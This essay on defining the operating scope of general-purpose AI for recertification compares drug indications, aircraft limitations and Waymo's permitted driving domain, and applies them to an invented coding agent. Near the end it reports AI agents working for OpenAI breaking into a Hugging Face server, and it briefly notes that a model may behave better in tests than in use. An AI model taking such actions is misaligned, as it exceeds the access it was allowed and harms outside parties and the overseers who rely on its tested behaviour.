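# Defining the operating scope of general-purpose AI for recertification

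## What an operating scope is, and how drugs, aircraft and driverless cars use one

An operating scope is a written statement of the conditions under which a system has been assessed and may be used. A medicines agency approves a drug for a given illness in a given group of patients. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft for certain weights and speeds. In California, a company may run driverless cars for the public only in the places and conditions on its permit. If those conditions later widen, the regulator may have to review the product again, wholly or in part, and that new review is recertification. General-purpose AI models, which use a single trained network to answer questions, write software and draft contracts, have no settled equivalent of an operating scope.

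Suppose a company sells other businesses a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on instruction. In January a reviewer approves the agent after testing it on the work of professional programmers. In those tests, the agent worked on a copy of the customer's code without an internet connection, and a person accepted or rejected every change. By September, the customers include a hospital group and a chain of schools. A retailer has connected the agent to its live servers, and a bank lets it work through the night and reads the results in the morning. Nobody has retrained the model, and it still has its January version number.

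In September, the January approval still means what it did for a customer who works the way the reviewer tested. It means very little for the retailer and the bank, because no reviewer has looked at the agent on live servers or without supervision, yet both can truthfully say that they bought an approved product. Each of these changes is an expansion, meaning a change that takes use of a system beyond its operating scope, whether or not the model itself changes. Checking only for new model versions would miss all of them.

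### Terms

The *model* is the trained network. The *system* is the model plus the software, tools, instructions and safeguards around it. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* builds it into a product or uses it. In the invented case, the company that sells the agent is the developer, and the retailer that connects it to live servers is a deployer. The retailer's software sends requests to the model on the developer's machines through an interface called an API, so the trained parameters never leave the developer. A model with *open weights* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

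People can change what a system does without waiting for a new model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A *scaffold*, or harness, is software around a model that gives it memory, planning steps, retries or tools. The bank in the example has probably written a small scaffold, a loop that gives the agent its next task when it finishes one and retries after a failure.

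A *trigger* is the stated amount or kind of change that requires a new review. Someone responsible *detects* an expansion by learning that it has happened or is about to. To *gate* an expansion is to make it impossible or unlawful until a review has taken place. Either can happen without the other. The developer of the invented agent might see from its customer list that a school has signed up but have no right under the contract to object. Or the contract might forbid unsupervised use while the developer has no way to notice it.

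### Drugs: a limit on what the maker may claim

A drug's *indication* is the condition and patient population for which a regulator has approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to state the indications on the label and support each one with substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials. The manufacturer may promote the drug only for those uses and must submit new evidence to add another. Doctors, however, may prescribe an approved drug for a different illness or age group if they judge it medically appropriate, which is called off-label prescribing.

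Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, compared the diagnoses for which American doctors used 160 common drugs in 2001 with the uses that the FDA had approved. About 21 per cent of the use was off-label, and the researchers found little or no scientific support for nearly three-quarters of that share. The figure is old and comes from office practice in one country, so it is a poor guide to the rate today. But it shows that an indication can be precise and rest on good trials while a fifth of actual use legally falls outside it. The figure was published five years after the prescriptions were written, and academics had to work it out from a commercial survey of doctors.

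A scope that followed this pattern would stop the developer of the hypothetical agent from advertising it to hospitals, but the hospital group could keep using it.

### Aircraft: a limit on whoever flies

An *operating limitation* is a binding condition on how people may fly a certified aircraft, such as a maximum weight, a speed the pilot must never exceed, or a ban on flight into icing. The operator is responsible for complying with it. Under the American rule, as printed in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2022), "no person may operate a civil aircraft without complying with the operating limitations" in its approved flight manual, markings and placards. Aircraft that need a flight manual must carry it on board.

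Aircraft operating limits work in large part because pilots can see them in the cockpit. The speed limit is a coloured line on the airspeed indicator, so the pilot can see when the needle crosses it and correct the speed. In most aircraft nothing physically prevents the pilot from crossing the line, though the flight computers of some airliners restrict what the controls can do. The limits are enforced mostly by law, and a pilot who ignores them risks losing their licence.

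If the hypothetical agent came with limitations like these, the retailer would break a rule by connecting it to live servers, regardless of what the developer advertised.

### Driverless cars: a permit that grows in stages

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. California's legal definition, which Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) reproduces, includes geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its own domain under those headings and provides a map. The domain covers every type of road open to ride-hailing, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway.

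Two state agencies control the map. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in them. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) recounts the history of the map up to its latest enlargement.

| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
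|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | by December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California, with a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

The last row shows by far the biggest expansion. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the earlier map as covering the Peninsula, San José and, in Los Angeles, mainly the area within the city limits. The new map covers the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border.

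The commission approved that step almost nine months after the DMV did. Waymo filed an updated passenger safety plan in January 2026, and in May the commission's staff asked for more information on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of the cars and how it looks after riders when service breaks down. San Diego's public transport authority protested that stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety, and they sent the authority's complaints about the taxi industry and local control to a separate rulemaking. In their view, the only open question was whether the updated plan met existing requirements for the enlarged domain. This is partial recertification, and its drawback is that it leaves no room for the objection that the original permission was a mistake.

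The DMV has since tightened its side. It updated its rules on 28 April 2026, by the account in California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so they came too late to govern Waymo's November 2025 amendment. Under the new text, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, seven changes require an amended permit:

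- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restricted condition named on the permit
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The manufacturer may not put cars with any of these changes on the road until the DMV approves. The commission has a looser rule, under which a company must file again when a change would "materially affect the approaches" in its passenger safety plan. Two people with the same facts may well disagree about whether a change meets that test, but they will agree on whether a speed has risen by more than 15 miles per hour.

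The DMV also requires evidence from the new territory. For a first permit, the maker of an ordinary car must drive 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. To amend the permit, it must drive 25,000 and submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The maker must also certify that the cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. A Waymo car that meets conditions beyond its limits should bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", in effect a safe stop.

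On 11 November 2026, the California DMV instead narrowed Waymo's domain by barring its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", a ground on which its April rules allow it to restrict a permit immediately. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then filed two recalls, and its cars kept running normally on city streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

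None of those cars had left the mapped area or the listed road types. The domain included freeways, and the published statement makes no exception for roadworks, though Waymo reserves the right to keep cars away from particular road features. Even a perfect monitor of the written boundary would therefore have raised no alarm. The DMV acted in response to incidents, and the corrective measures taken after similar incidents in May had not prevented them.

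### Four tests

These cases suggest four tests for any proposed limit: whether it is defined in terms someone can observe, whether the evidence came from inside it, whether someone will notice when it is crossed, and whether someone can stop the crossing.

*An observable boundary.* A boundary is easy to observe when it depends on speed, weight or position alone, and harder when it depends on a combination of conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, splits an operational design domain into a taxonomy (the parameters and their permitted ranges) and an ontology (how the parameters constrain one another). The tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, so a list of separate maxima will allow combinations that no one has tested. Experts can often write down the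 ranges, but the researchers consider the interconnections almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something like weather.

Their remedy is to build the boundary from recorded data. Each recorded condition that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor point *i*, with a score αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 as a new condition x moves away from it. The scores combine as

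α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

and x counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. A condition that scores 0.6 against each of two anchors, and nothing against the rest, gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The threshold comes from held-out data and a stated tolerance for wrongly excluding good cases. Samples known to lie outside must score no more than a lower limit, ξ, and when one scores higher the procedure shrinks the anchor's reach that contributes most. Christensen and colleagues tried this on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation case, so it is some way from a certification standard. Still, it is about as explicit as a boundary can get.

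Test cases should come from inside the operating scope and appear in the same proportions as in actual use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises cats correctly 95 per cent of the time and dogs 85 per cent. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94 per cent accuracy, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86 per cent. Both results are correct for their samples, but a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, would get 90.7 per cent.

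The same arithmetic applies to the invented coding agent. Suppose it damages a customer's data in one of every 1,000 web-programming tasks and one of every 50 database tasks, and that 95 per cent of the reviewer's test set was web programming. The reviewer would find about two damaging errors per 1,000 tasks. If new customers shift the mix to half web programming and half database work, the rate rises about fivefold, to more than ten per 1,000, solely because the clientele changed. Both kinds of task were in the test set, so a scope that listed the permitted tasks but not the proportions in which the reviewer tested them would not show this change as an expansion.

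An operating scope needs someone or something to notice when a limit is crossed. A pilot can see it on the instruments. A driverless car has sensors and a map to check whether it is still inside its operating domain, and Christensen and colleagues give this kind of monitoring as one of the main reasons for writing the domain down. Crossings are harder to detect in off-label prescribing, because the doctor knows and the pharmacist may guess, but the FDA learns little about individual prescriptions.

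An operating scope needs someone who can stop use from expanding beyond it. In California, driverless cars are designed not to drive themselves outside their approved domain, and a state agency can withhold or narrow the permit. The FDA can stop manufacturers from going beyond a drug's approved uses but, for practical purposes, it can't stop doctors. If nobody can refuse an expansion, it is still useful to know about, but the approval no longer limits use.

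### Why a general-purpose model strains the scheme

All of these schemes are designed for products with a defined job. Waymo's software drives cars. A blood-pressure drug may later prove useful for something else, but its maker starts with one condition and runs trials on it. The developer of a general-purpose model sells it without one intended use, and much of its commercial value lies in customers finding uses that the developer never listed. A regulator who asks for the model's indication gets either a very long list or a phrase like "business tasks", which excludes almost nothing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already extends the idea of an operational design domain to any AI-based system, as Christensen and colleagues note. But in aviation such a system normally has a defined function, and its operating conditions are given as altitudes, speeds and visibilities.

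Requests to a language model do not come with axes like that. An administrator and an intruder could use identical words to ask for a script that lists every machine on a company network. The German researchers kept neural detectors out of their method because a learned detector brings its own training and assurance problem and, in the kind of design they have in mind, would need its own operational design domain. A developer who uses a trained classifier to decide what is in the coding agent's scope has the same problem, and has to find out where the classifier works and where it fails.

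Responsibility is also divided among more parties. Waymo develops the driving software, runs the service and holds the permit, so the DMV has one company to contact. With the hypothetical agent, the developer sees the requests but not what happens afterwards on the retailer's servers. The retailer can see what happens there but cannot inspect the model. If the developer had released open weights, there might be no one who saw both the requests and the results, and no one able to refuse a request. Whether a certificate should then apply to the model, the system or each use is a separate dispute.

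A scope for the invented agent might limit it to working for business customers under contract, on copies of their code, without internet access or fine-tuning, using only the developer's scaffold, and with a person accepting every change. Most of these conditions are as clear as a speed limit, and the developer can enforce some of them on its own machines. The requirement that a person accept every change is harder to verify, because the developer's logs would show only that an acceptance came back, and a customer's script can send one as easily as a person can.

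## Choosing what the certificate covers: the model, the system or the use

A reviewer who approves the hypothetical coding agent must record whether the certificate covers the trained network, the product the developer built around it, or one kind of customer's use of that product. That choice determines which later changes count as expansions. For instance, a developer may replace the network with a newer one without changing how any customer uses the product.

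### The invented agent in detail

The developer in the example trains one large network and sells it as both a chat assistant for the public and a coding agent for businesses. For the agent, the developer has written a scaffold that breaks a customer's request into steps, edits files, runs the customer's tests and tries again when they fail. A page of standing instructions lists what the model should avoid, and a filter blocks requests that look like attempts to break into computers.

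In January the reviewer gave the agent 1,000 tasks, 950 in web programming and 50 on databases. A professional programmer judged each change. None of the tasks involved a hospital's code, and the reviewer did not look at the chat assistant.

### Certifying each use

Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do wrong, which is the practical reason for certifying uses instead. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that most auditors measure general properties of a model without first fixing the conditions in which people will use it. The number of possible applications, each with its own risks, then makes the job intractable. Her remedy is to borrow the operational design domain from driverless cars and give it headings that suit AI:

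- *Application*: the field of use, such as finance, law, human health or critical infrastructure
- *Users*: everyone involved, including the people whose data trained the model, the people it makes judgements about, and any human supervisor
- *Vector*: the routes by which harm can arise or spread, such as a sensor, the training data, an interface or the maintenance of the software
- *Protected characteristics*: age, disability, language, migration status and others
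- *Assets*: what an organisation could lose, from data and computing power to money and staff

An assessor checks every heading, even those that look harmless, for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. Each hazard's score is its probability multiplied by its severity. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different fields. Suppose the invented agent sometimes deletes rows from a database. In a retailer's test copy, someone loses an afternoon restoring them, but in a hospital's medication records, the deletion could kill a patient. The probability might be the same for both customers, but the severity differs, so a single score for "deletes data" would be wrong for at least one of them.

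Her heading for users is more demanding than a condition like "with human oversight". It lists nine roles for a person in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and taking responsibility for the outcome. The programmer in the January tests was there to correct errors, while a bank employee who reads the results over breakfast may be there mainly to take responsibility.

Protected characteristics are on the list because Khlaaf separates safety from doing what the customer wants. A chain of schools could ask the agent for software that ranks pupils and get what it asked for, but the software could put disabled pupils at a disadvantage. A reviewer who checked only whether the programmers were satisfied would miss that.

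Khlaaf also draws on aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks. This is a good argument against certifying a model for everything, but a weaker one for certifying each use separately, because an aircraft's type certificate covers a design together with its operating limitations. An airline that buys the aircraft does not apply for a new type certificate.

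AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* similarly concludes that FDA-style review translates most directly to finished applications, where someone can check whether the product is safe and whether it works. Reviewing the underlying model is potentially intractable, it argues, because a regulator would have to identify all possible harms in advance. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk might be a better guide there. The memo summarises a rapid discussion among specialists in medicines, law and AI, including Khlaaf. The participants did not always agree, so it is only informed opinion. But the point about whether a product works seems right, because a reviewer can measure whether a coding agent saves programmers time, while a general model has no single benefit to measure.

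Certifying each use would take a lot of work, and some of it would fall to customers. If the invented agent has 3,000 business customers in 40 industries, someone has to assess at least 40 uses, and a hospital that wants its own use approved must produce evidence about a model it can't inspect. AI Now's group accepted that application review would need clear documentation of the base model, including its training data. Certifying uses also wouldn't stop an intruder who wants help breaking into a company, because the intruder won't apply for a certificate. The EU's AI Act ties its high-risk duties largely to a system's intended purpose but has separate rules for general-purpose models.

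### Certifying the model by its worst case

People who misuse a model don't care what its developer intended, so a reviewer could ignore those intentions and identify the most harmful things anyone could do with the model. Several AI companies already do roughly this in their frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies in which a company names dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and commits to protections once a model has them.

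Anthropic made a judgement of this sort about its model Mythos, as Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. The company decided against general release because of the model's hacking ability, and firms including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined an effort to fix the weaknesses Mythos had found in important software. Some people doubted that the model was so dangerous. But if Anthropic was right, a label restricting Mythos to defensive work would not have made general release safer, because attackers could ignore the label.

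*Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) uses the same reasoning to recommend that regulators approve foundation models, the general networks on which other products depend, before they reach the market. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It found the models at least as complex and more novel, with risks that could be just as severe. It argues for reviewing the model itself because so many products build on one network that a single failure could spread to all of them. A reviewer who finds a fault in the network also spares each hospital and bank from finding it separately.

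A worst-case certificate is not much use to an ordinary customer of the invented agent, though. The reviewer would test whether the network can write a working attack on a bank, which would reveal little about how often the agent damages a database by accident. The worst case is also hard to determine, since other people can make a model more capable after its release.

The bigger difficulty comes when a model could help attackers. If it can't give them serious help, the reviewer can approve it for this risk without conditions. If it can, the developer will probably still want to sell it, with a filter and checks on who the customers are. The reviewer then has to judge whether the filter and the checks work, and those are parts of the system. A certificate for the model alone will therefore settle less as models become more capable.

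### Certifying the deployed system

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an AI agent that screened new customers for money laundering at a Vietnamese commercial bank. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tuan and Sanyal were running the agent in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal work, and caught the fault in simulation. Testing the model on its own or describing its use would probably not have revealed the fault, which was in the software between the two.

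They propose to certify an *agent operational envelope*, which they define as

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- Π, the permission boundary, is the set of actions the agent may perform.
- Σ, the domain scope, is the set of subject areas in which it may reason.
- Φ contains the safety properties, conditions that must hold in every run.
- Γ contains the regulations that bind its decisions.
- Λ is the level of autonomy, from L0 to L3.

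At L0 the agent only suggests, and a person approves every action. At L1 a person approves its plan. At L2 it acts within set bounds and asks for help when its confidence is low, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal's worked example is a compliance analyst at L2, which may flag suspicious transactions and file reports about them but may not approve loans. One of its safety properties is that it must never tell a customer that they are the subject of a report.

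In the January tests, the invented coding agent's envelope would have been roughly as follows. Π allows it to read and edit files and run tests in the copy, Σ is web and database programming, Φ includes never writing outside the copy, Γ covers the data protection rules that bind the customer, and Λ is L0.

A run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject matter is within Σ, and every rule in Φ and Γ holds, but this test doesn't check Λ. The bank that lets the agent work through the night has moved it from L0 to L3, yet each edit may still be a permitted action on a permitted subject, so the run would count as compliant. A reviewer could close the gap by adding "a person accepts every change" to the safety properties, but someone would then have to check that a person did.

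The certificate is a second bundle containing the envelope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict, the date and a cryptographic signature. The signature ties it to one version of the agent's code, one version of the model and one version of the ontology. The ontology is a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules, and the scenarios come from it. Any change to the code, model or ontology voids the certificate. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs sign-off from a senior person, and the rest fail.

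An overall pass rate is a poor measure of safety. In the previous section's invented figures, the coding agent damages a customer's data in one of every 50 database tasks. It would still pass 98 per cent of a test of only these tasks, and so get approval. Tuan and Sanyal describe their thresholds as illustrative and have not calibrated them against accidents in real use.

The researchers' experiment tested ways of writing the test scenarios, but not the certificate itself. They compared four methods across five combinations of industry and country, in the United States and Vietnam. In each, a language model wrote scenarios, working from the agent's role and industry alone, a grid of invented personas and scenario types, loose extracts of the ontology, or the full structured ontology. Each method produced 15 sets of 30 scenarios. The researchers counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements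 the scenarios covered.

| What the language model had to work from | Requirements covered, on average |
|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% |
| Personas and scenario types | 33% |
| Extracts from the ontology | 45% |
| Full ontology | 48% |

Only the lead over personas remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it appeared again when two other language models wrote the scenarios. The researchers also planted 25 faults in the agents. Scenarios from the full ontology caught 40 per cent of them, the lowest figure of the four.

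The certificate is meant to require scenarios that cover 95 per cent of the applicable rules, but the best method reached about half of that. No agent in the pilot reached the pass rate for approval. In the main experiment, one language model both wrote and judged the scenarios. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. The definition is useful as a template for a written scope, but there is little evidence that anyone can yet certify an agent against it.

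### Whether a frontier model meets the conditions for approval

A certificate has force only if some authority can examine the evidence and refuse certification. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. A firm must test its product before it takes the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They set out the conditions that had to hold in the drug industry for this to work, and ask whether they hold for frontier AI, which they define as costly general-purpose models with potential for serious misuse and wider harm to society.

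Drug regulators have an identifiable thing to regulate, the molecule, which the law helps to define. Carpenter and Ezell find no equally clear unit in frontier AI. Critics have called the existing legal definitions of risky models both too broad and too narrow. Fine-tuning and scaffolds can alter a model's risks after approval, while a new model with much the same design and data as an old one might not count as new. The lack of a clear unit also makes evidence harder to pool. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. If each customer of the coding agent has connected different tools, an accident at one is weak evidence about the others.

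Frontier models come closer to meeting the condition that the firms be identifiable, since the companies that train them are few and well known. Far more companies deploy them. These deployers often make decisions that affect the risk, and they may lack the expertise, money and access to the developer's private information needed for proper testing.

The regulator also needs tests that measure risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver and what the damage looks like, and they have statistical models of how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to severe harms from AI, and some of those harms may be ones that nobody has imagined. *Red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is biased towards scenarios that people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the financial stress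 tests before 2008, which left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

The regulator also has to be able to see that testing and development are happening. Drug companies must register a molecule before they try it on people, and hospitals and insurers would notice a medicine that had skipped the process. AI developers document their work inconsistently and have reasons to keep it private. A very large training run is difficult to hide from the owner of the data centre, which gives regulators some hope of detecting new models. That doesn't help them detect smaller changes, such as the loop the bank wrote for the hypothetical agent, which might be 50 lines of code.

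Enforceability is the last condition, and it depends on detecting violations and having an organisation to punish. Having a small number of dominant developers would make enforcement easier, but laboratories in countries with looser rules would make it harder. Theft would also make it harder, because someone can copy and run a stolen model, whereas a drug that fails its trials mostly goes unused.

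Even the FDA struggles to hold companies to their promises once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. AI Now's group likewise argues that regulators have the most power before a product enters the market and much less afterwards. This is a problem for recertification, because expansions happen after approval. California addressed it for driverless cars by requiring new approval for each listed expansion, so that the company again needs something from the regulator.

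Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but they write that nothing in their analysis "should be construed as an impossibility result". American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale only in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop through similar learning, but they caution that a severe enough accident might happen before regulators have learned what they need to.

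The conditions don't all favour the same certificate. A regulator who certifies models deals with a few known companies but faces the risks that are hardest to measure. A regulator who certifies uses can count defined harms, as drug regulators do, but has thousands of applicants, many of whom can't test what they bought. A system certificate at least fixes the unit being certified, but it splits the evidence among many small systems.

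### One licensing body or several

Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to a licensing regime because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are so broad that it is hard to imagine a single body overseeing them all. He also worries that such a body would face pressure from the industry and its opponents, and about giving it so much power over so basic a technology. He would instead require transparency about the most serious risks, fund government testing for national security, and create a network of private organisations to check developers' claims about their safeguards.

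The objection is strong against a body that licenses models for every purpose and every risk. It is weaker against the plan in *Safe before sale*, which predates it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes one approval gate for the foundation model and another for critical or high-risk applications, with existing sector agencies reviewing uses according to their risk. A medical regulator would judge the hospital's use of the coding agent without needing an opinion on the bank's. The model gate could also be limited to a few severe dangers, and Ball's own list of cyber-attacks, biological weapons and long-range autonomous systems would be a reasonable start. His worry about concentrated power remains, and the institute shares it in part. It warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies and that regulators may come to rely too much on industry expertise.

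Ball's alternative has its own weakness, because outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She argues that real enforcement is lacking if the only people able to audit a system work for its maker. A private verifier also needs a stated scope as much as a regulator does, because no one can check a claim that an agent is safe without knowing the conditions in which the claim is meant to hold.

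In October 2026, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator before release, as drug companies must, which he said takes about a billion dollars' worth of work per drug. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him calling this "the very least we should have for AI". In a later interview with the Guardian, covered in Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he said companies should give an independent authority very good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He compared the present approach, in which companies release products and face lawsuits later, with the handling of thalidomide, the drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects.

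Thalidomide is a good argument for checking before release. The statistical standard is harder to apply to AI, because the FDA evaluates whether a drug does more good than harm for a specific indication, rather than in general, and the indication determines which outcomes to count. Taken literally, Hinton's comparison leads to approving uses, though he asks for approval of models.

Approval before release would also come too late for some harms. Financial Express' *Same as pharma* recounts that, earlier in 2026, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so a certificate that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for some development work too.

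American policy has not settled whether certification should cover the model, the system or the use. The White House's outgoing AI adviser ruled out formal licensing in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). In October, it was still unclear which models the administration's unpublished review framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

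### What each certificate would cover by September

By September, the hypothetical agent's customers have changed how they use it. The table also includes three changes the developer might make. Its column for uses is based on Khlaaf's headings, and its column for systems is based on the operational envelope.

| Change | Certificate for a use | Certificate for the model | Certificate for the system |
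|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group signs up | New review if health counts as a separate application | Still covered | Depends on the permitted subject areas |
| Retailer connects live servers | Same application, but a new interface and new assets at risk | Still covered, if testers gave the model such tools | Outside the permitted actions |
| Bank runs the agent overnight in its own loop | Same application, but a different role for the supervisor | Still covered, if testers tried long unsupervised runs | Outside the autonomy level, and arguably a different system |
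| Developer rewrites the standing instructions | Still covered | Still covered | New review |
| Developer swaps in a newer network | Same use, but on old evidence | New review | New review |
| Developer adds a search tool to the chat assistant | Not affected | Still covered | Not affected, as the assistant is a separate system |

The model certificate stays valid whatever the customers do, so it is poor at detecting expansion. However, it is the only one of the three that directly addresses an intruder who ignores the stated use. The retailer's and the bank's changes rightly trigger a review of the system certificate, because they alter tools and supervision, which that certificate describes. But the system certificate is too sensitive to the developer's edits, since a company that adjusts its instructions every week could not go through a full review each time.

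The system is the best choice for a written operating scope. Limits on tools, supervision and customers don't belong in a certificate for the model alone, and writing them again for every use would repeat most of the work. The system certificate can include the model's worst-case test as evidence, with tighter limits for worse results. It can also cover most uses by setting limits on them, but uses in which a mistake could injure someone should have a separate review.

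The hospital group is the hard case because its coverage depends on how the reviewer words the scope. It is covered if the scope is "software for business customers", but if the scope is "web programming on systems that hold no patient data", it is no longer covered from the day one of its programmers opens the medication records.

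## Limiting what the system is used for

Someone has to define in writing what the agent may be used for, including whether the hospital's programmers may open the medication records with it. For a drug, that definition is the indication, and any use it leaves out is off-label. AI developers mostly list prohibited uses instead and permit the rest, including uses that nobody has tested.

### How developers write use limits now

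A *usage policy* is the part of a developer's terms that restricts what customers do with its models. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbade tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed some sensitive uses, including health care, on conditions such as review by a qualified professional. Both policies would apply to a clinic that let a chatbot advise patients, but they do little to limit how the hospital's programmers use a model, because they are writing software rather than giving advice.

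Developers also publish a *system card* with each major model, a report on its abilities, failures and safeguards. Readers can learn from it how well the model attacks computer networks, but usually not whether anyone tried it on hospital software. The *model card* that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019 was closer to an indication, with a section for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs, whose intended use is easy to state. California has partly revived the idea for general models by requiring their largest developers to publish intended uses.

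A useful limit has to be more specific than "coding" or "health care". *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) separates the *use case*, a broad field such as hiring, from the *use*, the particular problem to solve, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The *context* is the circumstances, including who works with the model and who receives the output. The paper also distinguishes a use from a *task*, the technical approach to the problem. For example, summarising documents is a task, while summarising the transcript of a particular meeting is a use.

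The reviewer of the invented agent tested it on two kinds of task, web programming and database work. In the hospital, the use might be a query that lists a patient's current medicines, and the context a ward where nurses read the result on a screen and give the drugs. The developer can recognise the task from the request, but most of the danger comes from the use and the context, which the request may not mention. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM offer a design with an illustration, so nobody yet knows how consistently two people would fill in the same headings.

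### When a customer changes the purpose

The EU's AI Act attaches legal consequences to a change of use. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Some purposes make a system high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets into a school and judging whether someone is creditworthy.

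Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose systems. The company then has to manage the risks, document the system, keep logs, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system.

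Suppose the chain of schools uses the invented developer's chat assistant to score applications for admission. The schools would then have a manufacturer's duties for a network they cannot inspect. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. But that requirement does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One line in a usage policy could therefore leave the schools without much of the evidence they need to carry out their duties. This seems fair to a developer that sincerely doesn't want the business, but it is a poor way to get a dangerous use assessed.

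The coding agent is a less clear case. If the schools ask it to write an ordinary program that ranks pupils, they have arguably not changed its purpose of writing programs. The program may also be too simple to count as AI under the Act, though it could do the same harm as the chat assistant.

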